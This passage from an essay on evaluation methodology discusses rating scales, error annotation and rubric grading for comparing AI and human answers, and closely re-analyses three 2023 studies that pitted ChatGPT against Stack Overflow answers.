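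The question should also specify the intended reader. In *Expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Gemini responses to patient questions*, surgeons judged how easily a patient of average health literacy could understand each answer. If the question hadn't mentioned the patient, a surgeon might reasonably have called an answer clear because another surgeon could follow it. Similarly, the expression `String[]::new` in the human answer about arrays is clear to a working Java programmer but baffling to many beginners.

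The surgeons' scale was less helpful because its five points had only the labels "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". One rater may call an answer "good" that another would call "fair". Sevgi and colleagues defined the points more clearly when they asked how close a doctor's list of possible diagnoses came to the right one. A 3 meant that the list included something closely related that might have helped, a 4 that it included something very close but not an exact match, and a 5 that it included the diagnosis itself. Two raters who disagree about such a score can check the list to find out why.

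An item on completeness for programming questions might look like this:

> How much of what this asker needs does the answer contain? Ignore its length and whether its statements are true.
>
> 1. Nothing the asker could use.
> 2. Some useful material, but not the main step.
> 3. The main step, but the asker must work out something else before the code will run.
> 4. Everything the asker needs to run the code.
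> 5. Everything the asker needs to run the code, and enough explanation to adapt it.
>
> - I am unable to judge.

The human answer about arrays would get a 3 because it is missing imports. The model answer would get a 4 or a 5, and its false sentence would lower its correctness rating instead. Raters might still struggle to ignore that sentence, and a later section covers whether people can rate aspects separately.

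An option for raters who can't judge an answer is easy to get wrong. In part of *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists said whether they agreed that an answer was accurate, with 1 for "disagree", 2 for "unsure" and 3 for "agree". On this scale, four psychiatrists who are all unsure produce the same average, 2, as two who agree and two who disagree, so the average doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. "Unsure" belongs outside the scale. Hu and colleagues gave their engineers a separate "unable to judge" option and left those replies out of their final statistics. Researchers should still report how many there were, because a large number may mean that they recruited the wrong raters, and the answers that people can't judge are probably not typical of the rest.

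Some qualities are best in moderation. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated the length of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), so 3 was ideal. The model answers averaged 3.4 and the physicians' 2.4. This scale is much more informative than asking whether an answer is concise, but its averages can be misleading. If half of a model's answers are far too short and half are far too long, the average is still 3. Reporting the share of answers rated 3 would avoid this problem.

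Researchers who need an overall verdict should ask raters for one directly. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had physicians rate answers from people and from older models on eight separate statements, without knowing the sources. The human answers scored significantly higher for reliability, clarity and new information. The "overall" scores did not differ significantly, but each was the median of a physician's eight ratings, and the physicians never said which answer they preferred.

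### The HelpSteer3 form

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers that publish their instructions to raters in full. The instructions were used for a set of more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training language models. Both answers in each pair came from models, so the results do not cover human answers, but the rating form is among the most detailed available. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. The form describes every point on every scale.

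Combining correctness and completeness in one rating breaks the rule about asking one thing at a time, and the descriptions of the scores don't fully fix the problem. A 4 allows "a small amount of missing information" but nothing misleading. A 3 covers answers that mix correct and incorrect information or that miss some details. The human answer about arrays, which is true but lacks its imports, would probably get a 4. The model answer, which is complete but contains a false sentence, would get a 3. The scale therefore has a built-in priority, which is that a small error is worse than a small omission. That may be right for most programming questions, but raters and readers differ on such judgments.

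The scale for coherence and clarity has a similar problem, because raters had to deduct marks for repetition and irrelevant material. The engineers in Hu and colleagues' study often found model answers both more readable and more padded. On the HelpSteer3 form, they would have had to combine those two judgments into one score, and a middling 3 would have hidden the study's most interesting result. The separate scale for length, which runs from succinct to verbose, helps only a little. It doesn't define a best length, so a high score shows that an answer is long for its question but not whether the detail is welcome.

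Raters also stated an overall preference, which had to be consistent with their helpfulness ratings. "Much better" required a difference of at least two points, and raters who thought two answers equally good had to lean slightly towards the shorter one. These rules make the data tidier for training a model, but they also mean that the close match between ratings and preferences on this form is not evidence that the two methods generally agree. The high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89) also calls for caution, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing outlying judgments and the comparisons on which raters disagreed most.

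The form has no "unable to judge" option for individual aspects. Raters could look things up online, and those who judged code had professional experience, but a software engineer who knows Python well may have only a vague idea of whether a piece of Rust is correct. Such a rater has to guess, and the guess looks the same in the data as a confident score.

The checkboxes are probably the most useful part of the form. Below the joint score for correctness and completeness, raters could separately tick "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". In the arrays example, they would tick the first for the model answer and the second for the human answer, a difference that the joint score doesn't show. But a tick shows only that something is wrong, so a developer looking at the model answer's rating would still have to read the whole answer, and know enough Java, to find the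 incorrect sentence about null arrays.

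## The case for marking errors and missing content

Supporters of the third approach want to replace general impressions with narrower questions, such as whether a statement is false or whether the answer includes the import lines, because other people can check the rater's judgment. Anyone who doubts that the model answer's sentence about null arrays is false can run the code with a null array and watch it fail, but there is no such test for a 3 out of 5 for correctness or a preference for answer B. Two raters may still disagree, but their disagreement will be about a specific statement or omission.

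*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) argues that every score or ranking already rests on flaws the rater noticed, so raters may as well write them down. Readers of a study can then apply their own weights to the recorded flaws, as they can with aspect scores.

Some evidence also suggests that preferences respond only weakly to false statements. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used software to score pairs of answers on nine aspects and tested which scores best predicted people's choices in about 5,000 comparisons. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, and factuality had only a moderate influence. This finding is suggestive at best, because software measures factuality imperfectly, which would make factuality look less influential than it is.

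### Marking the faulty passage

Error annotation is most developed in machine translation, where many researchers use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a professional translator reads a translation segment by segment (a segment is usually a sentence), with the whole document in view. The translator highlights each error, chooses a category such as accuracy, fluency or style, and decides how serious it is. Each error then adds a penalty to the segment's score:

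| Type of error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major: the whole segment is too garbled to mark error by error | 25 |
| Major: any other | 5 |
| Minor: punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor: any other | 1 |
| Neutral: a matter of taste | 0 |

Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. In the model answer about arrays, a rater would highlight "If either array is null, this code treats it as empty" and mark it as a major accuracy error, which carries a penalty of 5.

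Freitag and colleagues chose the penalty of 5 for a major error by trying values from 1 to 10 and picking the one that best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. The MQM standard recommends 10. Neither value is based on a measurement of how much a major error harms a reader.

Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to ten sets of English-to-German translations of news articles, three of them by people. The machine translations date from 2020, so their scores don't describe current systems, but the comparison of methods is still useful. The two ordinary human translations averaged 0.75 and 0.91 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine. In an earlier official evaluation, in which raters scored segments from 0 to 100, one of these two translations came fourth, behind two machines. A third human translation, which linguists had reworded as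 much as possible, came last in that evaluation but third with error marking, ahead of every machine.

Much of this improvement probably came from hiring professionals. When a separate group of professional translators gave each segment a plain score from 0 to 6, they also put all three human translations first. The marks added detail about the kinds of errors. The machines lost about four times as many points as the people for mistranslations, while the people lost more points for adding material that wasn't in the original. The strictest rater gave about 45% more penalty points than the most lenient, so researchers should have the same rater mark both answers to a question where they can.

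The method carries over fairly directly to answers. For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts in seven fields highlighted the faulty phrases and sentences in answers to 698 questions and explained what was wrong with each. The next section covers a study in which other researchers coded 517 ChatGPT answers sentence by sentence. Raters can only mark errors they notice, and they can miss errors in text that sounds confident.

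Missing content is harder to mark because there is nothing to highlight. A translator can compare a translation with the original and see that a clause is missing. Someone rating the human answer about arrays can compare it only with the question and their own knowledge of Java. If the files they work in always have the imports in place, they may not notice that the answer leaves them out.

### Writing the criteria in advance

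Rubric grading deals with this by having experts decide what an answer needs before anyone rates it. A rubric here is a list of criteria for one question, each worth a number of points. For *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for legal and financial questions, experts wrote the criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Each criterion had to test one thing, not overlap with the others, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. Another expert then checked the finished rubric.

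*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) includes a good technical example. One question is about Tor, a network that people use to browse anonymously, and its bridges, which are entry points that Tor doesn't list publicly. It asks how a bridge can hide the use of Tor when a government could find bridges as easily as anyone else. The table shows the five factual criteria, slightly reworded, and the points that two invented answers would earn. Answer A contains no false claims but doesn't mention disguised traffic. Answer B makes all the right points but adds the false claim that governments can easily block every bridge.

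| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says or implies that a full list of bridges is hard to obtain | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Says that tools called pluggable transports disguise Tor traffic | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Confirms that governments can obtain and block bridges | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says that governments can easily block all bridge connections | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says that bridges do not hide the use of Tor | −5 | 5 | 5 |
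| Total, out of 21 | | 16 | 18 |

An answer earns the points for a negative criterion by avoiding the false statement, and its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{maximum possible points}}$$

Answer A scores 16/21, or 76%, and answer B scores 18/21, or 86%. Answer B wins despite its false claim because the rubric's writers made that claim worth 3 points and the explanation of disguised traffic worth 5. Someone who disagrees with those values can see which one to change.

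The percentages mean little on their own, because a blank page avoids both false statements and so scores 8/21, or 38%. Researchers could instead subtract points for false statements and divide by the 13 positive points. Answer A would then score 62%, answer B 77% and the blank page 0%. Meiklejohn and colleagues reasonably chose their rule to keep every score between 0 and 1, but it makes weak answers look better than they are.

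The researchers also added criteria for tone, simplicity and relevance to every rubric, which were harder to apply consistently. When a language model graded answers they had already scored, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.78 for the others. This is consistent with the argument for checkable questions, although the correlations measure agreement between a model and people, not agreement among people.

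### Experts' own answers on a rubric

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, did much to popularise rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models with the experts who wrote the criteria. For this set, 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer must do. These professionals also wrote an ideal answer to 33 of the questions. Two experts graded each answer without knowing its source. They marked every checklist item as a hit, partial or a miss, scored the answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, and ranked all the answers to the question.

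| | Experts' answers (33 questions) | Best model, Claude Fable 5 (413 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 61.9% |
| Average aspect score, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.14 |

The experts' answers also came first in 74% of the rankings that included them. A supporter of rubrics would point out that the model nearly matched the experts on general impressions, but the checklists showed that it had left out more than a third of what the experts considered essential.

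The design favoured the experts in two ways. First, the people who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. Second, Arnal and colleagues kept a question only if a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the question's checklist. When a question failed this test, its author had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both, which took about 30 attempts on average. The checklists therefore contain points that models tend to miss. The rankings are somewhat better evidence, since the graders hadn't written the answers, but the graders had the checklists too. A fairer test would use human answers from experts who had never seen the checklist.

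The checklists also improved agreement between graders by less than one might hope. Arnal and colleagues measured how similarly two graders ordered the answers to a question, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.34 for overall preference, 0.35 for aspect scores and 0.43 for checklist scores. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs of answers that two graders put in the same order is

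$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

which gives about 67% for overall preference and 72% for the checklists. Deciding whether an executive plan "covers" a requirement evidently still takes a good deal of judgment.

Medical studies show the same thing. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Agreement between physicians ranged from 67% on a demanding 19-point rubric to 95% on a set of questions about managing patients' care. Models used as judges differed even more. When scoring the same answers on the 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro awarded 74% of the points on average and Claude Opus 4.6 awarded 57%.

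In several of the studies behind these scores, models now long out of date matched or outscored the physicians. The contrast with EuroExec may come as much from who wrote the human answers as from the subject, because a clinician working through an unfamiliar case has no inside knowledge of the rubric.

### When the less complete report wins

People can prefer an answer that meets fewer of the criteria. This happened in 2026 at TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run by NIST, the American standards agency. In one task, AI systems searched a large collection of web documents and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with citations. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of the team's systems fared, one built on GLM-5, a model anyone can download, and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison was between two AI systems' answers.

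In the first batch of 17 topics, the GPT system covered 88.7% of the required information on average and the GLM system 82.1%. Yet the human assessors preferred the GLM system on 13 of the 17 topics, a result that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.006). On the school safety topic, the GLM system covered a third of the required points and won 13 of its 14 comparisons with other reports, while the GPT system covered five sixths and won only six of 14.

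The preference reversed in a second batch of 25 topics, where assessors tended to prefer the GPT system, but this time the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.110). Assessors in the first batch had simply compared the reports as a whole, while those in the second first listed the facts a good report should contain. Making the list may have led them to value coverage more, but the change could also be due to the different topics or to the GPT system's larger lead in coverage (70.2% to 60.5%, using lists that people had written).

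It is also unclear why the GLM system won the first batch. Its reports were shorter on average and, by a formula based on word and sentence length, easier to read on all 17 topics. But it did not win by more on the topics where it had the largest advantage in length or readability. The gap in coverage was fairly small, and a language model had decided which points each report covered, giving no credit for partial coverage. So the first batch is good evidence that assessors cared about something besides coverage, but much weaker evidence that they would knowingly give up important information to get it.

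### Objections to rubrics

A rubric only covers what its authors thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates how a missing criterion can leave a factual error unchecked and how a vague one can let an incorrect answer pass. Someone writing a rubric for the array question could easily overlook null arrays, and the model's answer would then get full marks.

One remedy is to look at some real answers before finishing the rubric. Meiklejohn and colleagues let their rubric writers see two model answers to each question. This helps to catch the mistakes that current models make, but may do less to catch the odd mistakes that people make, which matters if the rubric is meant to compare the two. Raters could also highlight any error that the rubric doesn't cover. That seems the better solution, because a rater who knows Java can mark the false sentence whether or not anyone expected it.

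Another objection is that rubrics reward long answers, since every extra paragraph is another chance to mention something on the list. At TREC, longer reports tended to have higher coverage, with an average correlation within topics of 0.42 in the first batch and 0.72 in the second when software had written the lists of required facts. This could put human answers at a serious disadvantage. In *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions about women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A patient may not need everything in the longer answer, but a clinician scored against a list of required points gets no credit for leaving out what is unnecessary.

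The usual reply is to penalise unwanted content, as the rubrics in *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) often do. One request was for the codes that identify housebound patients in a medical spreadsheet. An answer had to list all eight correct codes and no others, so one that added a few extra codes to be safe would fail. This works well when the right answer is a definite set. It is much harder to write a criterion for whether mentioning an `ArrayList` is helpful or padding, and researchers who want to measure that probably need to ask raters about conciseness directly.

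Penalties also don't address lucky guesses. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of four difficult diagnostic cases, about 40 words. A model trained on physicians' scores still gave its answers at least 80% of the points in every case. They suspect that some medical rubrics reward plausible guesses rather than sound reasoning.

Finally, rubrics take a lot of expert time. Grading the six model answers to one EuroExec question took about five hours, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Researchers can have a language model write the criteria instead, but the results so far are discouraging. In *RubricBench* (2026), standard model judges did no better than chance without a rubric, while the best result with human-written rubrics was about 85% accuracy. On safety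 questions, judges were right 25% to 30% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves and over 90% of the time with rubrics written by people.

Supporters can fairly reply that experts need to write a rubric only once, and it can be used for years if the subject doesn't change much, whereas a win rate against human answers requires new judgments for every new model. The grading may also become cheaper. Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and on three of the five tasks the model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another.

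## Why three studies of Stack Overflow answers reached different verdicts

In 2023, three teams gave Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and had people compare its answers with human ones. Raters mostly preferred ChatGPT's answers in one study and the human answers in the other two. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these results don't show how good models are now. But all three teams tested roughly the same model, so their results must differ mostly because of the questions, the raters and the rating forms.

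### Three designs for the same comparison

Two of the studies have lead authors named Kabir, so they are easiest to tell apart by university. At Virginia Tech, Kabir and colleagues had Java developers compare answers for readability and informativeness before picking one. At Purdue, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, combined a sentence-by-sentence search for errors with a small user study. In the third study, Xu and colleagues had participants score each answer separately.

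| | Kabir and colleagues, Virginia Tech | Kabir and colleagues, Purdue | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions rated | 32, on Java | 8, mostly on web programming | 40, on Java and Python |
| Age of the questions | All older than the model's training cutoff | Drawn from a mixture of old and new | All from 2022, after the cutoff |
| Raters | 30 Java developers | 12, of whom 11 were students | 7, with at least two years' programming experience |
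| Judgments | 300 comparisons | 56 comparisons | About 66 pairs of scores |
| Blinding | Yes, but not tested | Yes, but raters spotted ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time | Yes, but raters spotted it for 86% of questions |
| Scales | Correct, unsure or incorrect; five-point comparisons of readability and informativeness; a forced choice | Scores from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness; a forced choice | Scores from 1 to 5 on six aspects and overall |
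| Headline result | ChatGPT preferred in 203 comparisons (68%) | ChatGPT preferred in about 35% | Human answer scored higher in 54% of responses, ChatGPT's in 11% |

The Purdue team reported that participants preferred ChatGPT 34.82% of the time, but that would be 19.5 of the 56 pairs. One tie, counted as half a win for each side, would produce this figure, but the form did not offer ties. The researchers may instead have averaged the participants' individual percentages, which need not match a whole number of pairs. The abstract of one version of the paper gives the preference as 39.34%, but in the results that figure is the rate at which participants failed to spot wrong answers.

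The total of 66 responses for Xu and colleagues is inferred. They assigned two people to each of 40 questions, which should have produced 80 responses, but report that 14 of these (17%) never came because the participants felt they didn't know enough. Their rating form lists correctness, usefulness, diversity, readability, clarity and conciseness, but their results describe a small gap for "relevance", which isn't on the form. Relevance is probably diversity under another name, since the paper's conclusion has diversity in the same place. The two words mean quite different things, however, so this score is hard to use.

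### How much correctness counted

In the Virginia Tech study, most developers preferred ChatGPT's answer on 25 of the 32 questions and the human answer on five, and they split evenly on the other two. ChatGPT also led for every type of question, from 60% of ratings for debugging to 83% for questions about understanding a concept. All 30 developers rated three of the questions, which supplied 90 of the 300 ratings, but those questions don't explain ChatGPT's lead because it did slightly worse on them (62%).

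The researchers had also compared answers to a larger set of 130 questions themselves. Two of them worked independently, disagreed on 14 questions, and settled those in discussion with a third. They favoured ChatGPT on 97 questions and judged none of the human or ChatGPT answers fundamentally wrong. One question was how to read and write to the Windows registry, where Windows stores its settings. The highest-voted human answer pasted in 386 lines of code with little explanation of how they worked, while ChatGPT offered two short snippets, which a reader could easily prefer.

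Kabir and colleagues calculated how strongly each rating correlated with the developers' preferences, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Preference for ChatGPT correlated at 0.70 with its advantage in readability and 0.73 with that in informativeness, but only 0.26 with the correctness of its answer. They concluded that readability and informativeness had affected the developers' preferences but correctness had not.

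That goes too far. The readability question asked developers to compare the two answers, whereas the correctness question asked about each answer alone. A developer who marks ChatGPT's answer correct may well mark the human answer correct too, and then correctness gives no reason to choose either. A fairer test would use the difference between the two correctness ratings. The correlation between preference and the human answer's correctness was −0.27, and the two sets of correctness ratings varied by about the same amount. If they correlated with each other at $r$, then the correlation between preference and the difference in correctness would be roughly

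$$\frac{0.26 + 0.27}{\sqrt{2(1 - r)}}$$

This is 0.37 with an $r$ of 0 and 0.45 with an $r$ of 0.3. Either figure would make correctness a moderate influence. A separate test found no significant effect of the contrast in correctness, which is hard to reconcile with two highly significant correlations (both p < 0.00001).

Correctness also had less room to correlate with preference, because the developers marked ChatGPT's answer as correct in 77% of ratings. Given how many answers received each label, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.74, compared with about 0.84 for readability. That difference is too small to explain the gap between the observed correlations of 0.26 and 0.70. The developers probably did care about the errors they noticed, but less than about presentation and detail. Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that readability was still a strength of much newer models'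 answers to hardware questions.

The developers could also weigh only the faults they noticed. Their majority choice matched the researchers' own on 27 of the 32 questions. One of the five exceptions was a request for faster code. The researchers were very confident that the human solution was more efficient, but most developers did not choose it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make 48 real changes to Java files, it succeeded in only 22, often because its code did not fit what the rest of the project needed. Developers who read answers on a form don't see code fail this way, because they have no project to use it in.

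Correctness seems to have mattered more in the Purdue study. For correctness, participants gave the human answers an average of 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's answers 3.21. The human answers also scored higher for usefulness (4.21 to 3.42) and conciseness (4.16 to 3.69). Only comprehensiveness, which means the same as completeness, showed no significant difference (3.89 to 3.98). In interviews afterwards, ten of the twelve participants named correctness as the main reason for their preferences.

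Yet the same participants missed 39% of the incorrect answers, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Seven of them said ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations had made wrong answers look right. So the participants meant to judge correctness but partly judged presentation. The two user studies had different results for which answers people preferred, but in both, people could prefer a well-presented answer to a better one.

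### What counted as a wrong answer

The three teams report very different error rates for the same model. Developers in the Virginia Tech study marked 10% of ChatGPT's answers as incorrect, and 8% of the human ones. The participants recruited by Xu and colleagues reported a factual error in 27% of ChatGPT's answers and 2% of the human ones. They also thought that 52% of ChatGPT's answers fully addressed the question, compared with 84% of the human answers. Purdue's researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions.

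Much of this spread comes from how thoroughly people checked the answers. The Purdue researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources. Two of them started with small batches and revised the labels until their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, had risen from 0.45 to 0.83, then divided the remaining answers between them. The work took about 216 hours, or about 25 minutes per answer. Raters in the user studies at both Purdue and Virginia Tech spent around four minutes on each pair of answers.

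They judged 248 answers correct, which leaves 269 with errors. (The paper prints 259, but 269 matches 52%.) In 54% of the incorrect answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. Factual errors appeared in 36%, faulty code in 28% and misused terms in 12%, and some answers had more than one kind. Problems with length were even more common, since the researchers considered only 23% of all answers concise.

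An answer seems to have counted as incorrect if it contained any such error. The model answer about arrays fails that standard because its sentence about null arrays is false. A Virginia Tech developer could reasonably have marked the same answer correct, since its code joins the arrays. The 10% and the 52% therefore measure different things, and the 52% is not evidence that the developers were careless, although some probably were. In 23% of ratings, the developers couldn't decide whether the human answer was correct, and in 13% they couldn't decide whether ChatGPT's was.

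Researchers can also get a much more favourable figure for the model if they don't use human raters. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, used software to measure how similar GPT-3.5's answers were to the accepted human ones. About 85% scored above 0.5, which they called good similarity, and they contrasted this result with the Purdue study's finding that 52% of answers were incorrect. But similarity is a poor measure of correctness. Changing one function name can stop an answer from working while barely affecting its score, and a correct answer that takes another approach may score badly, as Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge. Xu and colleagues ran a similar check and found an average similarity of 0.86, yet their raters clearly favoured the human answers to questions from the same collection.

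### Old and popular questions

The most obvious explanation for ChatGPT's win in the Virginia Tech study is that it had easier questions. The team used threads that programmers had cited in the code of 357 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. All the threads were public before September 2021, when GPT-3.5's training data ended, so both the questions and the human answers were quite possibly in that data. Xu and colleagues used questions from 2022 to avoid this. One of their participants preferred a human answer because it solved the problem "with the latest knowledge".

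The 517 answers from Purdue provide a direct test, because the researchers deliberately sampled questions of different ages and levels of popularity.

| Questions | ChatGPT answers without errors |
|---|---|
| Top 10% by views | 55% |
| Average views | 46% |
| Bottom 10% by views | 42% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 53% |
| Posted after its release | 42% |

Both differences are statistically significant. If the two effects add, about 60% of answers to questions that are both old and popular would be free of errors, compared with 48% overall. About 40% of those answers would still contain errors.

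Having seen the questions before may have helped the model more in the Virginia Tech study than Purdue's comparison suggests. Purdue counted questions as "old" if they were posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so some were posted up to 14 months after the training data ended. The comparison therefore probably understates how much it helps a model to have seen a question before. A thread that programmers cite in their own code may also be better known than a typical question in the top tenth.

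The Virginia Tech researchers also gave ChatGPT clearer questions, writing a prompt for each one from its title, technical content and keywords. The prompt for a question about XML files, for example, is three short sentences including the title. The Purdue team pasted in the title, full text and tags unchanged. Since ChatGPT's most common fault in the Purdue study was misunderstanding the question, clear prompts may have prevented many mistakes. Nobody tried both kinds of prompt on the same questions, so this effect cannot be separated from those of age and popularity.

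The choice of human answers doesn't help to explain the result. The Virginia Tech team used the highest-voted answer as well as the accepted one, while the other two teams used only accepted answers. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports that people who saw only the text of the answers agreed with Stack Overflow's choice of best answer in 66% of cases, so the accepted answer is not always the strongest one. If anything, including the highest-voted answer should have made the comparison harder for ChatGPT at Virginia Tech.

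### The share of wrong answers

For its user study, the Purdue team chose eight of the 517 questions, five with an incorrect ChatGPT answer and three with a correct one. This is a sensible way to study whether people notice errors, but it makes the 35% win rate a poor estimate of how often people would prefer ChatGPT in general. A larger share of the answers were wrong than in the full sample (63% instead of 52%), and eight questions are too few to be representative.

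The participants' choices make it less certain that wrong answers explain why ChatGPT lost. They preferred ChatGPT in about 35 of every 100 pairs, and its answer was wrong in 77% of those cases. So in every 100 pairs they chose a wrong ChatGPT answer about 27 times and a right one about 8 times. Whether that means they penalised errors depends on how many of the pairs contained a wrong ChatGPT answer. That share need not have been exactly five in eight, because everyone saw the questions in the same order, could skip unfamiliar topics, and on average got through only about five before time ran out.

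| Share of rated pairs in which ChatGPT was wrong | ChatGPT's win rate when wrong | ChatGPT's win rate when right |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (five in eight) | 43% | 21% |
| 77% | 35% | 34% |
| 88% | 31% | 66% |

If the pairs matched the original selection, ChatGPT's wrong answers won more often than its right ones. If 88% of the pairs contained a wrong answer, its right answers won about as often as its answers did in the Virginia Tech study, and errors could account for the whole difference between the studies. Only a count of the ratings for each question could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Even then, the win rate for right answers would be based on four or five choices in total.

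Xu and colleagues sampled their 40 questions at random, without regard to whether ChatGPT had answered correctly, and the human answers still did much better. ChatGPT could therefore lose even when nobody had selected its failures. However, the questions were all newer than its training data, which probably led to more errors in its answers. Question age and the share of wrong answers therefore partly overlap as explanations for the different verdicts.

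### Experience and the chance to check

Twenty of the 30 developers at Virginia Tech had only one or two years' experience with Java. Novices might like a clear explanation and miss its mistakes, so perhaps more experienced raters would have preferred the human answers.

The study contains a rough test of this. The developers worked in six groups of five. In one group, four members had used Java for at least three years, compared with six of the other 25 developers. This more experienced group marked 22% of ChatGPT's answers as incorrect, while the others marked 7%. It was also the only group to call the human answers correct more often than ChatGPT's. Yet its members preferred ChatGPT in 66% of comparisons, almost exactly the overall rate.

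Five people is a small sample, and each group saw a partly different set of questions, so the group that found more errors may have seen answers that contained more. Still, the result suggests that experience affects what raters notice more than which answer they choose. The comparison between universities also suggests this, because Purdue's participants were nearly all students and preferred the human answers. Among these participants, Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between knowing a topic and spotting the wrong answer, though with 12 people they could have detected only a strong one. A more exact comparison isn't possible because the Virginia Tech team measured experience in years of Java, while the Purdue team used a self-assessment.

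Raters who can run code or look things up may catch errors they would miss by reading alone. The Purdue researchers encouraged participants to use search engines, tutorials and documentation, while the Virginia Tech researchers allowed searches when developers lacked the background to judge an answer. This difference could have helped the human answers at Purdue, but probably not by much. Participants there repeatedly missed or played down errors they needed documentation or a programming environment to confirm, and some asked for a way to run code beside the answer. With about four minutes for each pair, few people will set up a project to test a snippet. Randomly assigning some raters to run the code and others only to read it would measure the effect, but none of the three teams did this.

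### Forced choices and hints in the form

The Virginia Tech study required every developer to choose an answer, so developers with no preference could appear to have one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, raters gave both answers the same overall score in 35% of responses. This difference in handling ties can change a win rate substantially, and it makes the two results look further apart than they are. But it can't reverse the verdict, because ChatGPT would have won only 46% of responses even if every tie had been counted in its favor.

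Forcing developers to choose between the answers probably doesn't explain the Virginia Tech result either. Developers saw no difference in readability in 56 of the 300 ratings. If they were also indifferent overall in 56 ratings, and picked ChatGPT in all of them, removing those ratings would still leave ChatGPT ahead by 147 to 97. The Purdue study also forced a choice and got the opposite result. The data come closer to ruling out forced choice than any other candidate explanation.

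Length doesn't explain the pattern either. ChatGPT's answers were longer than the human ones on average at Purdue and only about half as long in the collection used by Xu and colleagues, and it lost in both studies. (The second average is a little misleading, because some very long human answers raised it. ChatGPT's answer was the longer one in 324 of the 624 pairs collected.)

The other questions on the forms are harder to dismiss. The Virginia Tech study asked developers to choose an answer "considering all factors mentioned above", namely correctness, readability and informativeness. Readability and informativeness were ChatGPT's strengths, and the list left out conciseness, on which ChatGPT trailed in the Purdue study. Developers who followed the instruction closely would have given ChatGPT credit for its explanations but given human answers no particular credit for being concise. The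 wording may also have raised the correlations of readability and informativeness with preference, since it told developers to base their preference on those aspects.

The form in the Purdue study influenced participants in the opposite direction. After stating each preference, they had to guess which answer came from a machine and say which answer, if either, was incorrect. By the second comparison, they knew to look for machine-written answers and mistakes. Xu and colleagues also asked about factual errors and had participants guess the source. The Virginia Tech researchers asked about correctness but not about the source.

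In both studies that asked raters which answer was ChatGPT's, they were usually right. Distrust could then have lowered its scores, which would fit the results, since ChatGPT lost only in the two studies whose forms told raters to look for a machine. But the influence may run the other way. Five of the Purdue participants said strange or impossible errors had helped them identify the machine, so some of them disliked the answer before they worked out its source. Being recognised didn't always hurt ChatGPT, either. Of the six participants who said style had influenced their preferences, four liked its polite, structured prose and two liked the casual tone of the human answers.

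Where ChatGPT won, the questions were old, the prompts were tidy, the answers were correct and the rating form favored explanation. A single experiment could separate the effects of most of these factors. It would use both famous and obscure questions, pair each human answer with a model answer already known to be right or wrong, and randomly give half of the raters Virginia Tech's form and the other half Purdue's. If correct model answers won as often on obscure questions as on famous ones, familiarity would matter only because it prevents errors. If the winner changed with the form, the forms would explain part of the disagreement in 2023.

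## Whether raters judge the quality they are asked about

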